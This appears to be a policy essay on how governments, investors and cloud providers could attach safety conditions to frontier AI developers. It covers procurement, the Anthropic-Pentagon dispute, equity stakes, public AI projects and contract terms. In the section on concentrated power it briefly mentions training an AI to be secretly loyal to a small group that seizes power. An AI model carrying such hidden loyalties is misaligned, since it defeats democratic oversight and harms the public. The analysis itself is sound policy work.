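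If the supplier then hides an incident, the agency can terminate the contract for default and charge the supplier any extra cost of buying a replacement. A knowingly false certification can also lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, as it can with a grant. Agencies can end most contracts just because they no longer want them, though they have to pay for work already done.

The heaviest ordinary penalty is debarment, which excludes a company from new contracts across the federal government, usually for up to three years. Officials must give the company notice and a chance to respond. Other contractors also generally can't give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for off-the-shelf commercial products. An AI model that anyone can buy might qualify for that exception, so a debarred developer could keep some of this business.

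A clause that covers the whole company can also deter suppliers, as institution-wide conditions can in biology. A developer might spend $5 million a year testing one government model to keep a contract worth $100 million a year, but stop selling to the government if the clause also delayed all its commercial releases.

### The AI clauses that exist

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who gets a benefit, the agency must test the system beforehand, assess its effects and keep monitoring it. M-25-22 covers the AI that agencies buy. Their contracts must bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission, and make it practical to change suppliers.

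A third memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, implements President Trump's order against "woke AI". Suppliers of large language models must follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and give agencies basic documents about the model. Under the order, a supplier that loses its contract for breaking the principles may have to pay for removing its model.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, published a draft AI clause in March 2026. The clause would have required suppliers to protect government data and report security incidents. It would also have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose, and stopped the AI from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies.

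None of these documents deals with catastrophic risk, so a developer can comply with all of them without testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. They also cover only AI that agencies buy or use, so they impose nothing on a model that the developer keeps for itself or sells only to private customers.

The "woke AI" order shows that the government is willing to make a model's behaviour a condition of buying it. But a developer can often meet such a condition by building a separate version for the government and leaving its other models unchanged.

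### Anthropic's contract and the two limits it kept

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) used other companies' platforms to access Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts this history and identifies most of it as undisputed.

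Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its public one. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI kill without a human in control. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it couldn't see what the department asked Claude and couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The department evidently accepted this arrangement at first, because it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

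In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department now wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, extending the demand to Anthropic's competitors.

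Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence business, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats don't fit together well, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

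Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments like Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud services to the military, from renting Anthropic the computers it runs on. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

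On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, signed the memorandum that described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". The formal notices reached Anthropic the same day.

### The reasons each side gave

The department's main argument, made by Hegseth, was that a supplier could not have a veto over military operations. Many people who distrust him would agree that elected governments should direct armies. Michael also said that Anthropic had suggested in a December 2025 meeting that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits, and any commander would worry about depending on such a call.

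The department also argued that it could not trust Claude. Michael's memorandum called it a black box and warned that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during a war. This argument was weaker, because by the time of the August ruling the department's lawyers had accepted that Anthropic had no access to deployed models and that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models.

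Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mistakes would kill people. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways lawmakers never anticipated, so a promise to follow existing law would not protect them. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

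A developer is well placed to give the first of these reasons, because it knows how its model fails. The second is a complaint about the law, and fixing the law is normally Congress's job. But nobody was asking Anthropic to stay silent until Congress acted, and as the seller, it could choose not to sell its product for some purposes.

A spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two limits would have restricted the department little in practice. But it could reasonably have worried about who would interpret them in borderline cases and whether the next supplier would ask for its own limits.

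### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
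| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Position in late November | Still blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond before acting. The timing helped persuade her. Nobody in the government had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and the penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal.

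Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read this as covering hidden acts, so a supplier that openly insists on a contract term falls outside it. Her ruling also barred most of the agencies she named from carrying out Trump's order to civilian agencies. She stressed, though, that the department was free to choose another supplier.

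The Washington court was reading a different law, Section 4713, which refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how something works, so that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes from the company's petition. On that reading, the judges could accept that Anthropic meant well and still uphold the designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in the other case.

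Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law treated a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two courts also emphasised different facts, both of them true. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic can't access a model after delivery. The appeals court relied on Anthropic's own statement that it trains restrictions into Claude, which are there before delivery. The department tests each new model before using it, which should catch a model that often refuses orders but could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. The appeals court's worry therefore has some technical basis, although it applies to every developer that trains its models to refuse some requests, including all the leading ones.

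If the ruling stands, the department could treat the safeguards of companies other than Anthropic as a supply-chain risk whenever it reasonably feared that they would interfere with work it considered authorised. A developer that wanted defence business would then have a reason to remove safeguards before being asked to.

Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20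 November.

For now, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in defence work. The surviving designation does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

### What the government asked for and what it got

In this case, the government offered a developer money and asked it to be less careful, at least by the developer's own standards, whereas in biology it asks the laboratories it funds to be more careful. It used the same tools that a supporter of safety conditions would want to use, including a clause in every contract and the exclusion of any company that refused it.

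This was only partly due to who was in office. A buyer wants a product that does what the buyer asks, and gains little from the many safety restrictions that protect other people, such as the Americans whose data a surveillance system might collect. NIH has a milder version of this conflict. It wants its scientists to produce results, but a laboratory accident would embarrass NIH and might infect its own grantees. Congress could reduce the problem by writing the safety clause itself instead of letting each department choose its own. The Vanguard USA mentions one Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon.

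Anthropic also refused, although the government had increased *L* in the compliance test to many times the value of the original contract. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, while the company estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers also contacted the company with worries about the dispute.

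Some developers might still give in. Lin blocked most of the penalties within a month, so Anthropic never bore the full loss. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" of the company, which implies a very large *C*. A developer less attached to a restriction would probably give it up to avoid a smaller loss. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safety measures in that agreement were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

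The government also needed Anthropic. In April the company gave officials access to Mythos, a new model with strong cyber capabilities, and the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use it. NIH rarely depends on a particular university in this way, because another university will usually want the grant.

A future administration could use the same purchasing power to demand stricter testing. But this episode gives developers some evidence that a company can refuse, sue and keep growing. Anthropic's record public offering in November went ahead while one of the designations was still in force.

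### Grants and shares in the chip industry

A purchase gives the government leverage only while it wants to keep buying. Loans and investments can last much longer, and they involve larger sums.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provides the best recent example of a strong condition on industrial funding. A company that takes a grant to build chip factories must agree not to expand advanced chip production significantly in China or other countries of concern for ten years. The restriction covers the whole corporate group, including factories it pays for itself, and the Department of Commerce can recover the full grant if the company breaches it. The department also added its own terms, such as requiring companies that asked for more than $150 million to submit a plan for their workers' childcare.

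Chip makers accepted these terms because the grants were large even for them. Intel's award in November 2024 was worth up to $7.9 billion. A programme of that size for frontier AI could require a developer to test all of its models, but it would have to offer something that investors do not already provide.

In August 2025 the government gave up some of its funding conditions on Intel and received shares that carried very little control. It took 433.3 million new shares, nearly 10% of the company, at $20.47 each. Of the $8.9 billion price, $5.7 billion was CHIPS grant money that Intel had been awarded but not yet paid, and the rest came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. According to Intel's announcement, the government got no board seat and no special right to information, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The deal also removed the earlier terms that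 let the government claw back money or share in profits.

One term did work like a condition: a warrant that lets the government buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its factory business. When the market price is well above $20, the warrant penalizes existing shareholders for a sale the government doesn't want. A similar warrant in an AI developer could become usable if the company released a frontier model without an outside safety test, which would penalize its owners directly without a fine.

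The government can also obtain much stronger rights. In June 2025 it received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. It obtained the share, without buying it, as a condition of approving the company's takeover by Nippon Steel, a deal the president had the legal power to stop. A golden share in an AI developer could include a veto over risky releases, but the government would first need something comparable to withhold.

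### A federal guarantee for OpenAI's borrowing

OpenAI briefly seemed interested in a federal loan guarantee, which could have given the government a way to set conditions. At a *Wall Street Journal* event on 5 November 2025, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might "backstop" the financing of its data centres, meaning that taxpayers would repay the lenders if OpenAI couldn't. She soon said that the word had muddied her point and that the company was not seeking a backstop. The next day Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. He said it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories, which would mainly help other companies.

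A government loan guarantee would have been a good opportunity to impose safety conditions. If OpenAI borrowed $50 billion and the guarantee lowered its interest rate by two percentage points, it would save $1 billion a year and should accept any conditions that cost less than that. The loan agreement could require outside audits and pre-release testing for every model the company trained, since lenders often restrict what a borrower does across its whole business. If OpenAI breached the agreement, the government could demand early repayment, a very serious threat to a company with such heavy losses.

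Demanding early repayment of a government-guaranteed loan might be too severe a penalty to carry out. If the demand pushed OpenAI into default, the government would have to repay the lenders itself. Officials would therefore be under pressure to excuse a missed safety test, especially if a profitable new model was OpenAI's best hope of repaying. NIH takes no such loss when it suspends a grant. A smaller penalty, such as a fee that rises with each breach, would be easier to enforce.

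### Public stakes in AI developers

Shares create a similar conflict, because the government would profit when a developer released models sooner. They are also expensive. At November 2026 valuations, 10% of OpenAI would cost about $125 billion and 10% of Anthropic about $200 billion. A 10% shareholder can also easily be outvoted.

OpenAI has proposed public ownership for a different reason. Its April 2026 paper on industrial policy suggested a public wealth fund to give Americans a share in the growth that AI produces. Such a fund could still vote for directors with safety expertise, or sell its shares in a developer that refused outside audits, as Norway's oil fund does with companies that break its ethical rules. A sale would do little harm to a developer if other investors were eager to buy its shares. The fund would have more influence if it bought new shares directly from a company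 that needed cash, because it could write safety terms into the purchase agreement before paying.

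## The view that government should build frontier AI itself

On this view, grants, leases and contracts are indirect ways to influence decisions that the state could make itself. A government that paid for the training and controlled the work could set the safety rules as the owner. Officials could refuse to start a training run until a security team had approved the building, or stop one halfway because of a worrying test result, and no company could reject their terms. Buying shares in an AI developer would give the government less control, because it would still have to persuade the managers or outvote the other owners.

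Traficonte's *Government Research* finds that around 45% of the US federal research budget has gone in recent years to work by agencies' own scientists, national laboratories and other government-funded centres. His examples include NIH's Vaccine Research Center, which identified the part of the coronavirus that the Moderna vaccine targets. He argues that government research has an advantage in risky projects that need enormous scale, many kinds of expertise and long-term funding. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well, although investors have so far been willing to fund it at that scale.

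NIH can give orders to its own laboratories only because it runs them. This gives it no authority over a drug company's laboratory, and it needs grants to influence universities. A public AI project would likewise start with authority only over itself. Anthropic and OpenAI could carry on as before unless the project took away something they needed.

### Four designs

The proposals fall into four broad designs. Where they leave questions open, the table shows what each design would most naturally lead to.

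| Design | Who could start or stop training | Who would own the model | Could private developers continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security project | Federal officials, if their contracts with companies say so | Depends on the contracts | Yes, but they might have to wait for chips |
| Public option | A public agency | The government | Yes |
| International laboratory | A council of member governments | The laboratory or its members | Yes, unless members restrict them at home |
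| Partial state control of companies | Company managers, subject to a government veto | Usually the company | Yes, though the state could stop work at companies it controls |

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known American proposal for a national security project. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or beats humans at every mental task. The report recommends that Congress provide money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommends giving AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence purchasing, which makes suppliers fill those orders before any others.

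The recommendation doesn't settle who could stop a training run or who would own the result. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. If so, the government would still have to bargain with developers. The Department of Defense had a contract with Anthropic, and Anthropic still refused the department's terms. Officials who wanted the power to stop training would need to write it into the contract before work began, and a developer with many other customers could ask a high price for it.

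The commission also aimed to win a race, which doesn't encourage caution. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government.

Other supporters stress the risk of theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Outsiders can't easily check this, but governments have more experience than software companies in protecting secrets from foreign spies.

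Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, propose a public option alongside private developers. The government would build data centres, run its own cloud service, organise public data for training and hire its own engineers instead of relying on contractors. It could then work on problems that companies neglect, such as improving veterans' benefits, and would depend less on any one supplier. They cite Elon Musk, whose control of the Starlink satellite network let him affect American policy in Ukraine, as an example of such dependence.

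The Anthropic dispute supports their point about dependence, but it also suggests a danger, because a government that owns its model can drop safety rules as easily as it can impose them, without anyone else's agreement. If the Department of Defense had owned an equally good model, it would not have needed to argue with Anthropic about surveillance or autonomous weapons. It could have set its own limits, or none beyond what the law required.

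Sitaraman and Pascal pair the public option with separate rules to control private companies, similar to those for railways and electricity suppliers. These rules could, for example, stop a cloud provider from also developing models. They deal mainly with market power, but they would apply even to companies that took no public money.

Governments would share control of an international laboratory. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where each member state has one vote on the governing council. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, explores how governments might build AGI together in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). A companion note, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. In a podcast about the series, Forethought discusses an alternative based on Intelsat, the satellite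 organisation founded by governments in 1964. Votes in Intelsat depended on investment, which gave the United States more than half of them at first, so the United States would probably find this model easier to accept than one vote among many.

CERN is an awkward precedent for frontier AI in other ways. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results public, but publishing an AI model that could help someone build a weapon would be reckless. No company wants to build a rival particle collider, but several already build frontier AI models, and an international AI laboratory could not stop them. Each member government would have to restrict its own developers, usually by passing a law.

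The fourth design leaves training inside existing companies but gives the state some control over it. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) examines nine governments' efforts and calls one approach "state-corporate fusion". BABL AI's *New Vanderbilt Paper Charts Global Surge in Government-Led AI Development* describes this as direct government influence over national technology companies. In China, for example, a state-backed investor owns 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary but can appoint one of its directors.

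A government could also take the power to stop training without owning anything. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a hypothetical case in which the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and the president can halt it. The company would still own the model and decide how to sell it. Buying outright control would be far more expensive. At November 2026 valuations, half of OpenAI would cost about $625 billion and half of Anthropic about $1 trillion, and neither purchase would give the government control over Google or Meta.

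### How likely a government-led project is

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* also describes a three-hour forecasting workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The policy experts had experience in places such as the Department of Defense, the CIA and AI companies' public-sector divisions. Participants made estimates alone, read one another's reasons, looked at historical data, and revised their estimates after a discussion.

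They were forecasting who would build the first AI that makes leading teams' research on algorithms and model designs ten times faster. In principle, a panel could test such a system by comparing ten weeks' work from teams without recent AI with one week's work from teams that had it. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop training and also acquired the finished model to use as it wished.

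The participants' central estimates averaged 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%. These estimates assume that someone in the United States builds such a system first, by the end of 2035, so they aren't the chance that the government will start a project. Participants' ranges for what an ideally informed forecaster would say averaged 11% to 61%.

They divided the 34% among five forms:

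| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| A consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% |
| One private company under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| A government laboratory that takes over a company's project | 4% |
| One company under legal compulsion | 3% |

The participants therefore put most of the probability on arrangements that would probably need companies' cooperation. If they are right, officials would probably still have to bargain with companies even if the government led the project.

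A simple model based on historical data, giving equal weight to all five categories of past technology, produced a higher estimate of 59%. Government had led 78% of the very expensive American projects in the data, but only 23% of the important AI developments. Participants raised their estimates somewhat after seeing the data but stayed well below 59%. Several thought the AI might arrive before the government could organise a project, or that officials would prefer to acquire it after a company had built it.

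Eleven people can't settle a question like this, and their estimates hardly converged. Their initial estimates very closely predicted their final ones. The 34% is best read as evidence that a government-led project is a serious possibility, but it isn't precise enough to make much of the difference between, say, 25% and 40%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was much more confident. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and that the national security state would become heavily involved. Washington did become more worried in 2026, but the June order on early access to models and the September Accord both left companies in charge of training. That is some evidence against his prediction of heavy involvement.

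### Costs, and the public models that exist

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what a national project could do if money and political support were plentiful. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, and the Apollo programme 0.8%. When they wrote, the same shares of GDP came to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

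They then estimated how much training this could buy. Three years of spending at the Apollo rate would pay for enough chips to perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in a 100-day run. Pooling the AI chips that American companies were already on course to buy would provide the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled on roughly 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest training run when they made the estimate. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average.

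A project on the scale of Apollo would have a budget of about a third of what the four biggest data-centre builders expect to spend in 2026, though not all of their spending is in America or on AI.

The government's special advantage would be that it could pool chips now split among competitors. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power. But a company can't train its next model on chips it has handed to a national project, so a project on that scale would leave private developers much less able to continue, even if the law still allowed them to.

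Europe's plans are more modest. The European Commission wants to raise €20 billion, from public and private sources, for up to five AI gigafactories. That is about a tenth of what Amazon expects to spend in 2026. The money would pay for computing centres that others use, not necessarily for a model that a government trains and controls.

Switzerland has trained a public model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, or weights, and its training data came to about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

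6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Berg and Ho estimate that training xAI's Grok 3, from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than sixty times as many as Apertus. Apertus also falls below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Most of the rules for frontier models would not apply to it even if a private company had built it.

Falcon 180B, an earlier public model, came closer to the frontier. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, released it in 2023 after training it on 3.5 trillion tokens. The same rule of thumb puts its training at 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly a fifth of the computation that Berg and Ho report for OpenAI's GPT-4, released earlier that year. The Swiss later used more computation than Abu Dhabi had, but by then private developers had increased theirs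 much faster.

Public AI's *Airbus for AI* attributes national laboratories' difficulty in growing to insufficient funding, lower pay, regulation and fragmented markets. Lower pay could be especially hard for an American agency to fix. Federal salaries are ordinarily capped at a little under $200,000 a year, while OpenAI's staff received billions of dollars in shares in a single quarter of 2026. A contractor running the project could pay more, but the government would then lose some of the direct control that makes public ownership attractive.

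A public model can be useful without being at the frontier. Anyone can inspect how the Swiss team built Apertus, and Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* points to a nonprofit that offers free-standing web access to it. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) argues that public strategies should keep at least one fully open-source model close to the best private ones. That would reduce dependence on a few companies, but the state would lose much of its control as owner, because it can't recall weights that people have downloaded or stop someone from removing the safeguards.

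### How a public project could influence private developers

Suppose the government built a frontier model, tested it for a year and released it only to approved users. OpenAI would still lose nothing by refusing to copy these precautions, so its *L* in the compliance test would still be zero. It might even gain customers who didn't want to wait.

The project could change this by attracting OpenAI's researchers or customers, or by taking chips that OpenAI needed. Researchers might accept lower pay for work they considered safer or more important, and losing a few dozen of the best could slow a developer. Customers would be harder to attract if the public model was mostly for government use, as a public option might be. Chips offer the most leverage, because a DX rating would put the project's orders ahead of others. If officials could also decide which private developers got the next chips,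 they could require safety tests in return.

That would be a real condition, but it would come from the government's power over supply, which officials could in principle use without training a model.

A public project could also set a standard. Developers sometimes say a safeguard is impractical or too expensive. If a public laboratory had trained a frontier model in a data centre that could resist state hackers, it would know what the protection cost and how much it slowed the work. Regulators could then require similar protection, and insurers or business customers might ask for it. Many institutions without NIH funding follow the NIH Guidelines voluntarily, so a public standard can spread without a penalty. But a developer in a close race has more to lose from delay than most biology laboratories do, so a law might still be necessary.

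One workshop participant raised the idea that the government could instead ban private AGI research and hire the people who had been doing it. The public project would then set the rules for all American development, but the ban would be what binds private companies. Anyone who supports this design therefore accepts the case for legislation and also wants the government to fund a very expensive laboratory.

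### Concentrated power

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if the West replaced its competing developers with a single project. It tentatively concludes that this would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that the answer is very uncertain.

When several developers compete, each has staff who understand the technology well enough to notice misconduct at the others, and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also pushes each to sell access to its best systems. A single project could keep its best systems for itself, leaving everyone else with much weaker ones. It would probably also work closely with the president, who can pay more attention to one project than to five. Forethought worries that a small group could then use the AI to seize power, perhaps by training it to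 be secretly loyal to them.

Supporters can reply that a few private companies might end up with almost as much power, and that nobody elected their chief executives. Sitaraman and Pascal expect public AI to face more scrutiny from Congress, courts and the press than private AI does. A single project could also be limited to the main training and safety testing, as Forethought suggests, while many companies adapt its models and sell access to them.

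Forethought answers that such limits would depend on policy, and a project with enormous power might ignore them. A competitor is harder to remove because it has its own money and staff. This argument is persuasive against a project that replaces private developers, but much less so against a public option that competes with them. Adding a public developer could spread power more widely, provided the government didn't use its other powers to favour its own model.

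The design that best protects against concentrated power therefore binds private developers the least. A single project could impose one set of safety rules on all frontier work, but only because no other developer would be doing that work.

### Racing between states

A single project should reduce racing between American companies, since no rival would be about to release a better model. Forethought thinks this benefit may be smaller than it seems. Teams inside the project could still race one another, and regulation could slow competing companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies some reason to make safer products and find faults in one another's.

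The effect on China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its chips and gained a long lead, it would have time to pause when its systems became dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal American models, or even blockading Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from. Pausing a project that Congress had funded to beat China would also be politically difficult. Forethought's best guess is that the race would get worse, though it accepts that this could be wrong if China lacked the chips to respond.

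The purpose Congress gives a project could matter as much as the number of projects. The commission's proposal calls for a race, so its supporters can't easily claim that public ownership would bring restraint. An international laboratory would work better if China joined, but the United States and China would then have to trust each other with the technology they most feared the other would misuse.

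### Oversight of a secret project

Sitaraman and Pascal's expectation of more public scrutiny makes sense for a civilian agency that publishes its work but is much less plausible for a classified one. The workshop's participants put a 46% chance on the military or intelligence agencies controlling a successful government-led project. Reporters and outside scientists could see very little of such a project, and most members of Congress could see little more. Harry Truman learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president.

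Some secrecy would be necessary, because anyone who stole the model could use it without its safeguards. A single project would have fewer sites to defend and could use the government's best security. But it would also be a more tempting target, so Forethought thinks it is unclear whether it would be safer from China. The government could instead protect several private developers better, or require them to improve their own security, without taking over the training of their models.

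State ownership has not guaranteed safety in other secret work. The government built and owned the uranium plant at Paducah and will be cleaning it up for decades. Officials there could set whatever safety rules they liked, but they were also under pressure to produce uranium for the Cold War.

One reply is to separate the people who build the model from the people who judge its safety. Congress did this for civilian nuclear power in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had been both promoting the industry and regulating it. For nuclear weapons sites, Congress created an outside safety board in 1988 with access to classified information and the power to investigate, but the board can only make recommendations. A similar board for a public AI project could warn that a training run was dangerous, but it would need powers the nuclear board lacks to stop the run over the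 project's objections.

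## The view that investors and cloud companies can enforce safety terms

NIH has leverage over universities because it supplies much of their research money. On this view, investors and cloud companies have the same leverage over AI developers because they supply the money and computing for frontier AI. They could act as private gatekeepers, withholding both until a developer met their safety terms. Government would then not have to find something else that developers want, or build a model of its own. A contract also doesn't need a vote in Congress and can take effect as soon as both sides sign.

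Investors and cloud companies need a reason to ask for safety as well as the power to insist on it. NIH has a reason because it is a public body that answers to Congress for accidents in the laboratories it funds, whereas Amazon answers to its shareholders. The view also does not apply to Google and Meta, which pay for their own models and data centres.

### Safety terms that a contract could contain

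Investors, lenders, cloud companies and insurers already use seven kinds of contract term that they could adapt for safety.

| Contract term | How it works | A possible safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat or veto | An investor appoints a director, or some decisions need its consent | The developer can't release a frontier model without consent |
| Staged payment | Money arrives in instalments as the company meets targets | The next instalment depends on an outside test |
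| Acceptable-use term | A customer agrees not to use a service for certain purposes | The customer can't train a frontier model without agreed security |
| Suspension of service | A provider cuts off a customer who breaks the terms | The provider halts a training run until the developer fixes a breach |
| Information right | The company must share accounts, plans or warnings | The developer reports serious incidents within 72 hours |
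| Debt covenant | A borrower makes promises to its lender, who can demand early repayment if it breaks them | The borrower passes a safety audit every year |
| Insurance exclusion | A policy doesn't pay for certain losses | The insurer won't pay for harm from an untested model |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor promises a developer $10 billion in four equal instalments and will pay the second only after an outside laboratory has tested the developer's newest model. If the developer refused the test, it would lose the remaining $7.5 billion. If testing delayed the release by a month and cost $1 billion in sales, the developer would do better to accept the test. But if another investor offered the same $7.5 billion without the test, *L* in the compliance test would fall to almost nothing. The first investor's leverage would also shrink with each instalment it paid.

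Cloud companies sometimes cut off customers. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, in January 2021 because of posts that encouraged violence, and the site was offline for about a month. In September 2025 Microsoft ended some services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance. Neither customer was worth nearly as much to its provider as Anthropic, which has promised Amazon at least $110 billion.

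### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. The two companies later set up a joint deployment safety board to approve major models before either company used them. The board resembled a biosafety committee with the funder as a member.

In late 2022 Microsoft, which was funding OpenAI, tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board had reviewed its safety. Microsoft was hurrying to challenge Google in search at the time. It denied skipping the review when the *New York Times* asked in 2024, then confirmed it after the story appeared.

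Microsoft's leverage was clear in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow, and he was back in charge within five days. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on the largest such deals, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that if OpenAI disappeared, his company had the people, computing and data to continue the work. Microsoft used its position to restore stability, which protected its investment. It then took an observer's seat on OpenAI's board but gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

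Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that it had kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models built after OpenAI reaches AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement doesn't define the guardrails. Under the new agreement, an independent panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

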